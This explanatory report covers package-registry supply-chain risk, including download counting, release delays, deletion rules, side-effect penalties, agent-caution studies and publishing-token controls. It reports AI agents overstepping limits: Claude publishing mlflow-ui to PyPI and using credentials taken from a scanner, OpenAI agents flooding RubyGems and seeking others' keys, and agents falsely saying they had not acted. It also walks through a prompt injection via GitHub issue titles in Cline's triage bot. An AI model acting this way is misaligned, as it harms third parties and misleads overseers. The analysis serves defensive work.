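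People also use PyPI as a content-delivery network, a service for distributing files of any kind, and Fiedler listed this as one form of abuse in May 2026. The files take up storage and administrators' time even if nobody installs them. This kind of abuse is also harder to define than malware, since many legitimate packages include large data files.

Empty packages are the hardest to judge. Mend.io reported that many gems in the flood were empty and suggested that the uploader was saving the names for later or trying to overwhelm the reviewers. An empty package can also be a precaution, as Eriksen's react-codeshift was. In late 2024, about 3% of the projects in PyPI's index had no releases.

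On its reporting form, PyPI asks for a link to the suspicious code, but an empty package has no code to link to. An administrator would have to guess the owner's intentions from the package's name and the owner's account. If the owner later uploads a harmful version, scanners can catch it only after it is public, and by then the package may already appear in other people's install instructions.

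## Who installs a package before it is removed

The mlflow-ui package that Claude uploaded to PyPI in July 2026 ran on 15 systems, all of which probably belonged to security companies. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of litellm, a library that many programs already used, and those versions had more than 119,000 downloads before PyPI quarantined them. The difference is mostly because more than a thousand machines request litellm every minute, while hardly anyone was looking for mlflow-ui. The malicious litellm versions were also available for longer, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

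### Five kinds of downloader

A mirror normally downloads each version of a package once, usually on the day it appears, and stores it without running it. Malware scanners also fetch new versions as soon as they can. Some only read the files, while others install the package and watch what it does.

Build servers assemble and test a program each time a programmer changes it. Many run each job on a new, temporary machine, so they download the same packages every time. A developer's laptop downloads less often because its install tool keeps a cache. Build servers also hold credentials, because a job often has to publish the finished program or send it to a cloud service.

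AI agents and the tools around them are the newest kind of downloader. Callum McMahon, the FutureSearch engineer who discovered the malicious litellm release, had not typed an install command when it reached his laptop, according to the company. His editor, Cursor, automatically loaded an add-on of the kind that gives AI models access to outside services. The add-on depended on litellm without specifying a version, so a helper program downloaded the newest one, which had been public for six minutes by FutureSearch's timeline. Claude Code and other coding agents load add-ons in the same way.

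In this case, the helper program downloaded litellm because it was following the add-on's list of dependencies, and no model chose the package. An agent that picks its own packages can also decide to make this kind of download, as the agents that read the react-codeshift skill files apparently did.

### What a download count includes

These downloaders are hard to tell apart in a registry's records. npm's *numeric precision matters*, a 2014 post, explains that the registry counts the package files it successfully sends out. The total includes downloads by build servers, mirrors and robots that download every package for analysis. It leaves out installs from a cached copy, which never reach the registry. A download count can therefore be higher or lower than the number of people who installed the package.

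PyPI doesn't show download counts on its project pages, partly because it considers them inaccurate. It does publish a record of each download, with the time, the file, the version and the name of the program that made the request, as described in the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*. Analysts can use the program's name to filter out some automatic traffic. PyPI Stats, a website that summarizes these records, leaves out four programs known to run mirrors.

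Even with the filter, PyPI Stats cannot separate build servers from people, and a scanner that installs packages with pip appears in the records as pip, just as a developer does. Mirrors also inflate the count of a package that few people use, because they download it anyway, and lower the count of a popular package, because one copy on a company's mirror may serve hundreds of employees whose installs PyPI does not record.

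A new package with no users at all still gets downloads. Tenable's *Download pumping* tested this by publishing packages to npm and uploading many versions of each. Mirrors and scanners came for every version:

| Test package | Downloads per version |
|---|---|
| Only the version number changed | 136 |
| Contained install-time code that stayed the same | 142 |
| Contained install-time code that changed each time | 158 |

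The security company had expected scanners to take more interest in install-time code. The figures fit that, but the differences are small and come from one package of each type. More importantly, an npm version may be downloaded more than 130 times without any user being involved. The react-codeshift package had fewer downloads than that on its first day, at 74.

Attackers have used this traffic to make a package look popular. In one case, they uploaded 428 harmless versions of the npm package ambar-src in two hours, waited three days and then added a malicious one. By then, the package had more than 30,000 downloads. It ended up with 724 versions and about 50,000 downloads, or roughly 70 per version, so Tenable's figures are not a fixed rate.

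### Why a download is not an execution

Download counts are a poor measure of how often a package's code ran. A mirror stores the file, and a scanner may only read it. Even after installation, some code runs only when a particular event occurs. The two malicious versions in the March attack on litellm worked differently, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* shows how much that difference mattered.

Version 1.82.7 contained harmful code in the part of litellm that runs a proxy server. The code ran only when a program imported that part, so a developer who used litellm just to call a language model was not affected. Version 1.82.8 used a .pth file, so once it was installed, almost any later use of Python on the machine would run the code.

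Download records don't show how many environments ran the malware. FutureSearch counted 23,142 pip downloads of version 1.82.8 and treated each as a separate environment in which it ran. But pip can download a package without installing it, one machine can download the same file several times, and some of the traffic was probably from scanners. Executions could also outnumber downloads. If a build server puts a malicious package into a container image, the registry records one download, but the code may run on every machine that starts the image.

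For mlflow-ui, the number of pip downloads (19) is close to the number of systems that ran the code (15), but either count may be incomplete. The first excludes downloads by programs other than pip. If Anthropic counted systems by the data that came back to Claude, the second excludes any sandbox that ran the code without an outside connection.

### Estimating installs in the exposure window

For a package that already has users, a simple calculation gives a first estimate:

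installs in the window = installs per minute × length of the window in minutes

It assumes that the rate is constant. If the rate changes, the installs have to be added up minute by minute.

The real mlflow package had 778,243 downloads on the day Claude uploaded mlflow-ui, an average of about 540 a minute. At that rate, a package as popular as mlflow would have been downloaded about 9,700 times in the 18 minutes before PyPI quarantined mlflow-ui.

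A developer would have had to mistype mlflow's name or follow bad instructions to get mlflow-ui, because Claude did not take over mlflow itself. Hakan supposes, as an illustration rather than a forecast, that 1% of mlflow's users made that mistake, which would give about 7,800 stolen credentials in the first day. Over 18 minutes, the same 1% would give about 97 downloads. There is no sign that any developer made the mistake.

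The estimate would leave out several factors even for a real takeover of mlflow. Many users request a fixed older version and would not receive a new release. Downloads also vary by hour and weekday, and 18 July was a Saturday, when programmers and their build servers are presumably less active. The length of the window could also be very different, since PyPI took over two and a half hours to quarantine litellm.

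### litellm and agent-framework

People, not AI agents, appear to have carried out the March attack on litellm. Snyk attributes it to a group called TeamPCP and reports that one component of the group's wider campaign uses an AI agent to find targets. The uploader in the November attack on agent-framework, a Microsoft package for building AI agents, is unidentified. The two attacks roughly test the calculation.

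| Package | Usual downloads per minute | Exposure window | Rate × window | Reported downloads of the malicious versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| litellm, March 2026 | About 1,700 | 152 minutes | About 258,000 | More than 119,000 |
| agent-framework, 17 November 2026 | About 4.4 | About 45 minutes | About 200 | Unknown |
| mlflow-ui, 18 July 2026 | None before the upload | At most 18 minutes | 0 | 19 by pip |

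For litellm, the calculation gives more than twice the real number. According to PyPI, this is because only 40–50% of installs were fetching the latest version, and the rest were pinned to an older one. A better estimate therefore also multiplies by the share of installs that accept a new release. A share of 46% makes the litellm figures match, but this doesn't test the method, because the share comes from the same download count. Using the same share for mlflow would reduce its estimate from 9,700 to about 4,500.

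The calculation fails for mlflow-ui because it covers only existing users, and the package had none. Scanners install new packages early, whether or not anyone wants them, so removing mlflow-ui after nine minutes instead of 18 might have spared few of the 15 systems. For a popular package like litellm, halving the time before removal would prevent about half of the installs.

FutureSearch reports 46,996 downloads of litellm in a 46-minute window, which differs from PyPI's. That window must be wrong, because it ends at 11:25 UTC and McMahon did not open the public warning until 11:48. PyPI's figures are therefore the ones to use.

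FutureSearch's count is still useful for estimating the download rate in the first part of the attack, which averaged about 1,020 a minute. Subtracting that count from PyPI's total leaves an average of about 680 a minute for the rest of the window. If both organizations counted the same way, the rate fell by a third, perhaps because warnings had begun to spread.

Many people who received litellm probably never chose to install it. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that list litellm as a dependency, and 2,054 of them (88%) would have accepted the malicious versions. Most of these set a minimum version but no maximum. Anyone who installed one of them during the attack could have received the malware too. The search covered only direct dependencies, so the total would be higher if it included packages that depend on those 2,337.

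In October 2026, litellm was compromised again when its own release system published a malicious version, 1.107.0. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces this to a master key left in a public code repository in May. Wang refers to a "threat actor" without naming one. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, reports that the version was on PyPI for 1 hour 44 minutes.

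The attack also reached container users. Four tags on Docker Hub and GitHub's container registry, including "latest", pointed to malicious images until 57 minutes after the malicious version was gone from PyPI. A company that gets litellm as a container could therefore have downloaded the malware after the Python package was safe.

The attack on agent-framework was much smaller, but it shows how an attacker can prolong the exposure by publishing a second malicious version after the first is removed. SafeDep's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026) puts the first version at 20:35 UTC. PyPI had stopped serving it by 21:08, when the attacker published another with the same purpose. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* puts the end of the danger at roughly 21:20. The estimate of 200 downloads is the average for a 45-minute period, based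 on the package's roughly 192,000 downloads a month. The attack took place on a Tuesday afternoon in the United States, so the actual download rate may have been above average.

Aikido considers build servers the worst affected because the malicious code ran with whatever access the build job had. One credential stolen from a build server can matter more than dozens stolen from abandoned test machines, and download counts don't reflect this difference.

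SafeDep suspects that an account created on the day of the attack uploaded both versions. PyPI does not publish who uploaded a file, and when SafeDep wrote, neither PyPI nor Microsoft had released a log that would confirm the suspicion. The following day, the account could still publish to agent-framework and five related projects.

This access made going back to version 1.26.0, the last clean one, a less reliable precaution. That version automatically installs four of the related projects and accepts almost any new release of them. If the attacker had published a malicious release of one of the four, a user who requested exactly agent-framework 1.26.0 would still have received it. SafeDep found no such release.

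### Why a scanner can become a victim

A scanner can examine a package by reading its files or by running it. Reading is safer and can be quick. SafeDep flagged the two agent-framework versions this way, 22 minutes and 4 minutes after their uploads. But reading can miss disguised code or code that arrives later, so many scanners install the package to see what it does.

A scanner that installs a package deliberately runs a stranger's code with the scanner's own access. In the mlflow-ui case, Anthropic believes that the security company's scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install, which was a serious mistake in a malware scanner. The scanner also had access to working credentials.

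Anthropic describes Claude using credentials from only one of the 15 systems. The other 14 also ran the code, so running it was not enough to cause a break-in. They may have had nothing useful to steal, but Anthropic does not establish how each was set up.

Sharma lists three rules that StepSecurity follows when it analyzes packages. Each package runs in a new sandbox, an isolated environment that the company destroys afterwards. The sandbox contains no credentials that give access to other systems. A monitor records every network connection, program and file that the package touches. This is a vendor's description of its own product, but the reasoning is sound: malicious code still runs, so the scanner can collect evidence, but there is nothing valuable for the code to steal.

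Of the three rules, keeping credentials out of the sandbox would have made the most difference to the company that Claude broke into. Destroying the sandbox prevents malware from staying on the machine, but malware needs only seconds to steal credentials. Blocking outgoing connections would also have stopped this theft, but a scanner that does so can miss malware, because a package that fetches its harmful part from a website may do nothing suspicious when it cannot reach the site.

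Build servers can use some of the same protection. Tenable recommends running each job on its own temporary machine with restricted internet access. A build server often needs real credentials, so its owner cannot remove them all, but the owner can limit which jobs receive them. For example, a job that only runs tests can run without the publishing password.

### Release delays

Developers and build servers, unlike scanners, seldom need a package in its first hour. With a release delay, the install tool picks the newest version that has reached a set minimum age. Anyone using a three-day delay would have avoided both malicious agent-framework versions and all three malicious litellm versions, since each was removed within hours.

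The settings differ between tools:

- uv, a newer Python installer, accepts a length of time such as three days. A user can set it for one project or for the whole computer.
- pip 26.0 accepts only a fixed date, so the user has to work out the date three days ago for each installation. In April 2026, PyPI announced that pip 26.1 would accept a length of time as well.
- npm has added an age check to its own client. pnpm, another client for the same registry, has a similar setting.

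PyPI advises users of pip and uv to switch on the delay themselves, and to do so for the whole computer so that nobody has to remember it. Dependabot's three-day default covers only the updates that Dependabot proposes, so it doesn't protect a programmer who types an install command on the same project.

Three days is a compromise. Tenable recommends waiting three to four days, reasoning that defenders usually find malicious packages within a couple of days at most. PyPI's slowest response to a report in 2025 took four days, so some malware would still be available after a three-day wait. The delay also has to apply to each version separately. The ambar-src package was already three days old when the attackers behind it added their malicious version.

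Users who wait three days before installing a new release remain exposed during that time to any security hole it fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, a similar service, therefore skip the delay for security updates by default. In pip and uv, a user can set the delay to zero for a single installation.

A lock file protects a project without this trade-off in timing, because the project's owner decides when to update. It records the exact version and hash of every package the program uses, and the install tool accepts nothing else. Anyone whose lock file predated the litellm attack was safe if they did not update it during those hours. However, a library's lock file does not protect the people who install that library, because their tools select versions again.

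A version number without a hash gives weaker protection, because a publisher could add another file to an old release. Willison reports that PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, which narrows this gap.

The usual objection to release delays is that they only work if someone else installs the package first. If everyone waits three days, nobody runs the package during that time, and any malware in it is still undiscovered when the wait ends. Willison concedes something like this when recommending delays "in the hope" that someone else will spot the attack. The litellm case supports the objection, because McMahon caught the malware only after his laptop installed a version that was six minutes old. A three-day delay would have prevented both the infection and his discovery.

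Scanners do not wait for a user to install a package before they examine it. They downloaded Tenable's test packages though no user had requested them, and SafeDep flagged agent-framework within minutes. The best evidence is mlflow-ui, which PyPI quarantined within 18 minutes, when apparently only security companies had found it.

This reply is convincing for malware that a scanner recognizes, but weaker for malware that shows up only in normal use. In the litellm case, PyPI received no report for 79 minutes, even though scanners had presumably downloaded the malicious versions by then. It is also unlikely that everyone will wait, because security updates skip the delay, some users need the newest version, and many will never change the setting. A company that adopts a delay today still benefits from these earlier installs, as well as from the scanners.

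The 15 systems that ran mlflow-ui were used to examine new packages before anyone else installed them, so they could not wait before running one, and only isolation could protect them.

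## What removal does not undo

Removing a package from a registry prevents further installs from there, but it does not delete copies that other people already have or undo anything the code did when it ran. The company that ran the agent can repair very little of this without other people's help.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: someone has a full record of that state, the person responsible can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A package on a public registry usually fails the last condition within minutes, because scanners and mirrors download it. The paper classes anything an agent deliberately delivers to outsiders as irreversible, even if the agent can delete the original.

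### What remains, and who can repair it

| What remains | Who can reverse it | What it takes | Can the agent's operator do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies on mirrors and in caches | Whoever runs each one | A quick deletion, but nobody has a full list | Only on its own machines |
| Lock files that name the package | Each project's maintainers | An edit and a new round of tests | Only in its own projects |
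| Container images that include it | Whoever built each image | A rebuild, and a restart of every container | Only for its own images |
| Code that has run | Nobody, though a machine's owner can wipe it | Minutes for a disposable sandbox, days for a company network | No |
| Stolen credentials | Their owner can cancel them | New credentials, and a search for misuse | No, but it can warn the owner |
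| Used version numbers and file names | Nobody, under the registries' rules | A new version number | No |
| Public advisories | The database's maintainers | A correction with evidence | It can ask for one |
| Maintainers' time | Nobody | – | No, but it can pay for the work |

Copies of a package can remain for years after the original is deleted. piwheels, a service that builds Python packages for the small Raspberry Pi computer, kept packages that PyPI had deleted, including a lot of spam. According to piwheels' *New features*, its maintainers had to write their own deletion process, which worked only after they sorted PyPI's logs into the right order.

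Services that process packages also keep what they generate from them. A developer who had pushed a gem by accident found that RubyDoc.info had already generated documentation from it (Purcell, 2015, *Removing a gem from rubydoc.info*). Its staff deleted the pages about six hours after the request. One such request takes little effort, but RubyGems warns that several hundred services receive a notice whenever somebody pushes a gem.

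For that reason, RubyGems advises publishers who include a password by mistake to change it at once, even if they yank the gem right away. An operator can do this if its agent leaks the operator's own password, but it could not change the security company's credentials that Claude took.

If a project's lock file recorded the malicious version, the project keeps requesting that version after the registry deletes it. The next installation then normally fails, which at least alerts somebody. But if the company's proxy has kept a copy, the project goes on installing it.

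Container images are harder to trace. The package's files are inside the image, so starting a container doesn't involve the package registry. Other people may also have built images on top of that one, and each of them has to rebuild their own.

Advisories are meant to outlast a package's removal, because someone may still have a copy. OSV's entry for the gem oaicx2721076 lists only version 0.0.1, so it should not affect a legitimate gem that later uses the same name with different version numbers. An operator can make such an entry more useful by confirming that its agent wrote the package and describing what the code does.

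Removing the packages does not restore the hours that RubyGems' maintainers spent on the May flood or the four days when new users could not register.

### Who may delete what

Deletion rules decide whether an operator can at least remove the original.

npm lets an owner unpublish a new package within 72 hours if no other package on the registry depends on it. After that, the owner can still unpublish it if nothing depends on it, it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and it has only one owner. Unpublishing is final, and nobody can ever use the same version number of that package again. An owner who removes every version must wait 24 hours before publishing a new one. If a package doesn't qualify, the owner can deprecate it, which adds a warning but leaves it installable.

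Even a package without users could exceed the download limit. In Tenable's test, mirrors and scanners downloaded each version of an unwanted npm package at least 136 times, so publishing three versions in a week would draw about 400 downloads. An operator who found such a package on the fourth day would have to wait for the weekly count to fall or ask npm for help.

PyPI has been much more permissive. *PEP 763* (Woodruff and Challande, 2024) reported that owners could delete any file, release or project at any time. It proposed that after 72 hours owners could only yank, though they could still delete pre-release versions. Woodruff and Challande withdrew the proposal in September 2025, after the discussion made clear that a Python Enhancement Proposal was not necessarily the right way to change PyPI's policy.

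PyPI has banned the reuse of file names since January 2015. *Closing the Delete File + Re-upload File Loophole* (Cordasco, 2015) quotes Donald Stufft's message announcing the ban. Before then, an owner could delete a file and upload a different one under the same name. The ban does not cover the project's name, which any other user will be able to take after the project is deleted, according to a PyPI deletion warning that a user quotes in *Delete an existing project on pypi and then create one*.

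Since April 2015, yanking a gem from RubyGems has deleted the file as well as its index entry. An age limit has applied since at least April 2024, when rubyFeedback (2024) complained about it in *Versions published more than 30 days ago cannot be deleted*. To delete older versions, owners have to ask RubyGems' support staff and show a legal or security risk.

On a container registry, deleting a tag stops people from requesting the image by that tag, but the image may remain available under its digest until the owner or the registry deletes the image itself. Registries differ in how long they keep untagged images.

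Most of these limits work for someone who notices a mistake within hours or days, but operators have found out much later. PyPI's change log dates Claude's package to 18 July, and Anthropic identified the incident on 24 July. RubyGems heard about OpenAI's agents only in September, when even the gems from the June batch were 85 days old. If any were still listed, OpenAI would have needed the registry's help to delete them.

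### The harm of easy deletion and of hard deletion

Deletion can hurt people who had no part in the mistake. In 2016 the owner of left-pad, a widely used npm package, deleted it after a dispute, and programs that depended on it stopped building. Jia (2017), in *Policy for deleting packages, releases, and artifacts*, recalls that people described the effect as "breaking the world". InfoQ's *Npm Updates Policy on Removing Packages* (2016) reports that npm then let owners remove packages without restriction only within 24 hours of publication, and put a placeholder under any name whose versions had all been removed.

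Woodruff and Challande list similar cases on PyPI. In July 2022 the maintainer of atomicwrites deleted the project to remove its "critical" label, without realizing that this would also delete every past release. The deletion broke several projects, including the popular testing tool pytest, until PyPI's administrators restored the files by hand. In April 2023 the makers of codecov deleted their package and later recreated it with one new release. Projects that depended on an older version stayed broken.

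Deletion can also erase work that others have done since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files that a person had edited after an agent. Restoring the saved original erased the person's work every time. A method that removed only the agent's change worked when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and stopped for a human decision when they were on the same line.

An operator that deletes its agent's package from PyPI may free the name for someone else to register. Rose (2017), in *RFC 2*, worried about install tools "suddenly picking up a new project" because a stranger had taken over a name that old instructions still mention. Reporting the package is better because an administrator can also prohibit the name. Reporting also preserves the evidence. Woodruff and Challande point out that defenders need samples of malware, and that a sudden deletion looks the same whether an honest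 owner is tidying up or an attacker is hiding something.

Strict limits on deletion keep an agent's mistakes in place. Of the 13 package registries Woodruff and Challande compared, nine restrict or forbid deletion by owners, including Rust's crates.io and Java's Maven Central. Administrators can still remove packages and have good reason to remove malware, but a harmless, useless package is less urgent. PyPI's policy allows administrators to remove spam and empty packages that only occupy a name, according to *AI-Induced Supply-Chain Compromise* (Al-Zofi, 2025).

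The best compromise in principle is to allow deletion when no other package depends on the one being deleted. npm (2020) justified relaxing its rules on this basis, noting that "people publish things by mistake all the time". But under this rule, anyone can block a deletion by publishing a package that depends on the one its owner wants to delete. An npm package called "everything" depended on every public package on the registry, which prevented their owners from deleting them. PyPI could not easily copy the rule, because some Python packages determine their dependencies by running code during the build, and PyPI would have to run that code to identify them.

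A participant in the *PEP 763* discussion suggested a "pending deletion" status that install tools could show users before a package's files disappear. This would help projects that depend on the package, but a malicious package should not stay installable in the meantime.

### Relative reachability

Researchers had tried to define irreversibility mathematically before language models could publish anything. Their work concerned reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Such a program may break things that the reward doesn't mention. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty for every state of the world that the program has made harder to reach:

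penalty = (1/N) × the sum, over all states s, of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

N is the number of states. The baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. In the simplest version, it is the agent's best chance of ever reaching s, from 0 if it never can to 1 if it certainly can. The max means that the agent is penalized for making a state harder to reach but not rewarded for making one easier to reach.

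In a hypothetical registry with three possible states, mirrors copy a package as soon as it appears, and the agent can delete the package and later publish again under the same name.

| Starting from | R to "name free" | R to "package published" | R to "package removed but copied" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name free (the baseline) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Package published | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Package removed but copied | 0 | 1 | 1 |

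After the upload, the penalty is (1 + 0 + 0)/3, or one third. If the agent then deletes the package, the penalty is still one third, because the copies remain and the agent cannot return to a state without them. If nobody had copied the package, deletion would have restored the first state and the penalty would have dropped to zero. Under this formula, removal restores the earlier state only if it comes before the first copy.

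A weakness of the formula is that it counts every state equally. In the example, if PyPI's administrators prohibit the name after removing the package, the agent can no longer reach "package published" either, and the penalty rises to two thirds even though the prohibition makes users safer. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, which people would have to supply.

The formula also works poorly for large numbers of packages. Suppose each name is either free or permanently taken, and a state is one combination of free and taken names. Publishing k packages then makes a share of 1 − 1/2^k of all states unreachable. The penalty is 0.5 for one package and 0.999 for ten, so the next 1,990 packages add less than 0.001. Under this formula, an agent that had already published ten packages would have almost no reason to stop.

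The baseline that a penalty uses to measure an agent's effects also matters. Krakovna and colleagues tested a simulated restaurant in which a dish of sushi moves along a belt towards a hungry customer. When the penalty compared the world with its starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. Comparing the world instead with what would have happened if the agent had skipped its latest action avoided this. On a registry, the starting-state baseline could reward an agent for preventing strangers from publishing. The skipped-action baseline also has to account for later effects, because a mirror copies a package after the agent has finished uploading it.

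With this baseline, relative reachability avoided all the bad behaviors the researchers tested for, but only in tiny grid worlds. The exact calculation requires the reachability between every pair of states and a simulator of what happens if the agent does nothing. Nobody has a list of the internet's states, and no simulator can predict who will install a package. An agent usually cannot see whether a mirror has copied its file.

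### Whether agents hold back before irreversible actions

No published test appears to measure whether agents hesitate before publishing a package. Several 2026 studies cover other actions that are hard to undo, and models look more careful when judging a proposed action than when carrying out a task.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models short scenarios, each with a proposed action, and asked whether to go ahead. In twelve pairs of scenarios, one action was reversible and the other was not, such as moving a file to the trash and deleting it permanently. The share of "go ahead" answers was 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points lower for the irreversible actions, depending on the model. Some pairs also differed in other ways, such as whether the task could succeed, so irreversibility may not explain the whole difference.

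The models were then given 48 of the scenarios, including some that weren't about reversibility, as tasks to carry out with tools. Every model asked the user less often than it had when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The second test also didn't show the models the proposed action or mention permission, so the drop can't be attributed to any one change.

Two studies of agents at work found that they were barely more cautious when a mistake could not be undone. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of coding agent and model on 69 kinds of maintenance task, including deleting an unsigned test package from a registry. Each instruction had 32 versions. Half described a contained setting, and half described a shared or production system where a mistake would spread and nobody could undo it. The agents acted in 65.5%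 of runs when the instruction described a contained setting and 64.0% when it described a shared or production system.

When the agents did act, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the combination. Vague targets caused most of these errors. The agents ran with confirmation prompts switched off, and the models were small or are now old.

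In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and decline or query the other. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models correctly held back in 58.5% of tasks that would change something and 61.8% of tasks that were only requests for information, so the prospect of changing something did not make them more careful. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have held back, they acted and then told the user that they had not. These models are at least a generation old.

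Newer models do better when their input includes a reason to stop. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to make an irreversible change to a record, such as cancelling a named passenger's flight, when two records matched the name. Depending on the condition, the search tool returned both records, one record and a total count of two, or one record with no sign of the other. They ran each agent 80 times per condition.

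| What the search showed | 36 earlier agents: runs in which they acted | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra |
|---|---|---|
| Both records | 20% | 0% |
| One record and a total of two | 54% | 0% |
| One record only | 79% | 93–100% |

The three newer models always looked up the second record when the total revealed it. When it didn't, they acted almost every time. Zhao and colleagues prove that if an agent's tools return the same results in both situations, it cannot do better without asking first. These results agree with Anthropic's replays of the PyPI incident, in which Claude stopped uploading by its planned route once a tool's output showed that the host was live on the public internet.

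Clear rules help too. Adding one line that limited the agent to what the user's words authorized cut the 54% to 9%. In Pochampally's tests, three models given a written rule for when to ask made the right decision at least 97.3% of the time. However, these tests were short, and Anthropic's reminder about scope lost much of its effect after three turns.

Waghmare and Sufi instead put the check outside the model, in a program that sorts each tool call into one of five classes, from no effect to irreversible. The program requires a person's approval before any action that would be hard or impossible to undo. They applied it to 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It would have paused all 29 harmful actions that they could trace to an attack, while a simpler rule requiring approval before any change would have paused 18. The program would have caught the other 11 only because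 it treats web requests as a possible way to leak data.

Sorting the tools is a matter of opinion. Sufi reviewed 148 of the program's ratings with an AI assistant, and only 75 matched. Most of the others were more severe in the review.

The program would also have interrupted each harmless run with about 1.6 requests on average. People may stop reading them. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts.

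## Controls on publishing credentials

A permission prompt in an agent's tool can stop a release, but people approve most of these prompts. Registries and build systems have their own controls on publishing, which apply whatever tool the agent runs in. These controls matter most when an agent works in a project that already has the right to publish. Claude spent most of its session getting an account before it could upload mlflow-ui, but a coding agent in an established project may find a publishing token in its working folder. A release from that project would also reach people who already use the package.

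How an agent can publish a package depends on its access. If it can read a stored publishing token, it can upload a package directly. Without the token, it may still be able to push changes to the project's code repository, and some repositories publish automatically after certain changes. An agent that runs inside the release job can use any credentials that job has.

### The Cline release

Cline is a coding agent that developers can install from npm. Early on 17 February 2026, someone used a compromised publishing token to release version 2.3.0 of its command-line program. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the release contained a single change, code that ran during installation and installed another open-source program, OpenClaw. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later.

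An AI agent had helped expose the token. In December 2025, Cline set up an automated GitHub workflow in which Claude read and sorted new issues (the bug reports and requests that users post). Anyone with a GitHub account could post an issue, and Claude could run commands on the machine that handled it. A stranger could therefore put instructions in an issue's title and trick Claude into carrying them out, a kind of attack called prompt injection.

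The triage workflow could only read the code and edit issues. But it shared a cache of build files with the workflow that released a new version every night, which had access to the publishing tokens. Anyone who controlled the triage workflow could tamper with the cache to run their own code in the nightly release.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness to Cline on 1 January. Cline did not act until Khan made the problem public on 9 February, and then it removed the workflows within 30 minutes. It also began replacing its tokens but deleted the wrong npm token, and somebody used the exposed one eight days later. The npm page on which Cline checked the deletion did not show the exposed token, so it listed no active tokens.

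The triage bot was therefore probably the route to the token, but this has not been proven. Socket calls the cache tampering "suspected" in a headline that the AI Incident Database lists among its sources for the case.

Cline describes the change as benign because OpenClaw is legitimate software. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) lists the release as malicious, which seems fair, since nobody who updated Cline had agreed to install OpenClaw. The advisory appeared about 52 hours after the release, which Cline had already withdrawn.

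### Limits on a token

When someone uploads a package with a token, the registry checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers that package. An agent that can read such a token passes these checks. Limiting a token to one package protects the account's other packages, and a short lifetime limits how long a thief can use it.

npm has been retiring its long-lived tokens. As GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) announced, it revoked all "classic" tokens, which gave broad access to an account, on 9 December 2025. Developers who log in from the command line now get a session that lasts two hours. For automated builds, they can still create "granular" tokens with narrower permissions. A granular token that can publish lasts seven days by default and 90 days at most, under rules set out in GitHub's *Strengthening npm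 security* (2025).

A 90-day limit on token lifetime might not have prevented the unauthorized Cline release, which came only 58 days after the triage workflow was created. A seven-day token would have expired in time if the thief took it before Cline removed the workflow. But maintainers who publish every night would have to replace such a token every week, which gives them a good reason to choose the longest lifetime npm allows.

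Until December 2020, RubyGems issued only one kind of key, which covered every gem its owner had, never expired, and let the holder publish, yank and change owners. In July 2026, RubyGems' *Security advisory* (2026) disclosed that when somebody signed in with an old version of the gem tool, the registry's delivery network could store the reply, which contained a new key, and send it to other people for up to an hour.

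This fault may have existed since October 2016. Old versions of the tool still accounted for 18% of sign-ins, and the current macOS includes one of them. A researcher at Truffle Security reported the fault on 6 July. RubyGems fixed it three days later and revoked every old key on 23 July. This appears to be the fault that OpenAI's agents had used to try to obtain other users' keys.

RubyGems found no sign that anyone had misused a key, but misuse could have gone unnoticed. Its logs cover only a small part of the nine years, and it records everything done with a key under the owner's name. It also had no alerts for a key used from a new address. Revoking a key doesn't remove another owner or trusted publisher that a thief may have added to a gem, so RubyGems asked owners to check both lists. Newer keys with limited permissions were unaffected.

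PyPI also offers tokens limited to one package, but even these help little if an agent can read them while handling text from strangers. Cullen, writing for the CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports of software flaws, advises developers to isolate build environments so that untrusted code never has access to publishing credentials. Cline's two workflows ran as separate jobs, but the shared cache connected them.

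### Two-factor confirmation

Two-factor confirmation at the time of publishing requires something outside the project's files, such as a hardware key that a person has to touch. An agent can prepare the release and start the upload, but it has to ask the maintainer to touch the key. A maintainer who trusts the agent may do so without checking the release.

The three registries require the second factor at different times. PyPI requires it for logging in to the website, but not for uploading with a token. RubyGems lets users choose whether requests made with an API key also require it. Users who had turned this on were protected in July, because nobody could use a leaked key to publish or yank gems or change owners without the second factor. Users who required it only for the website, or only for the website and signing in with the gem tool, did not have this protection. RubyGems is considering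 a wider two-factor requirement in 2026.

npm requires a second factor for publishing during the two-hour login sessions, and since December 2025 it has switched on a two-factor requirement by default for new packages. Automated builds cannot touch a key, so npm offers granular tokens that bypass the check. GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) explains that users have to select this option themselves.

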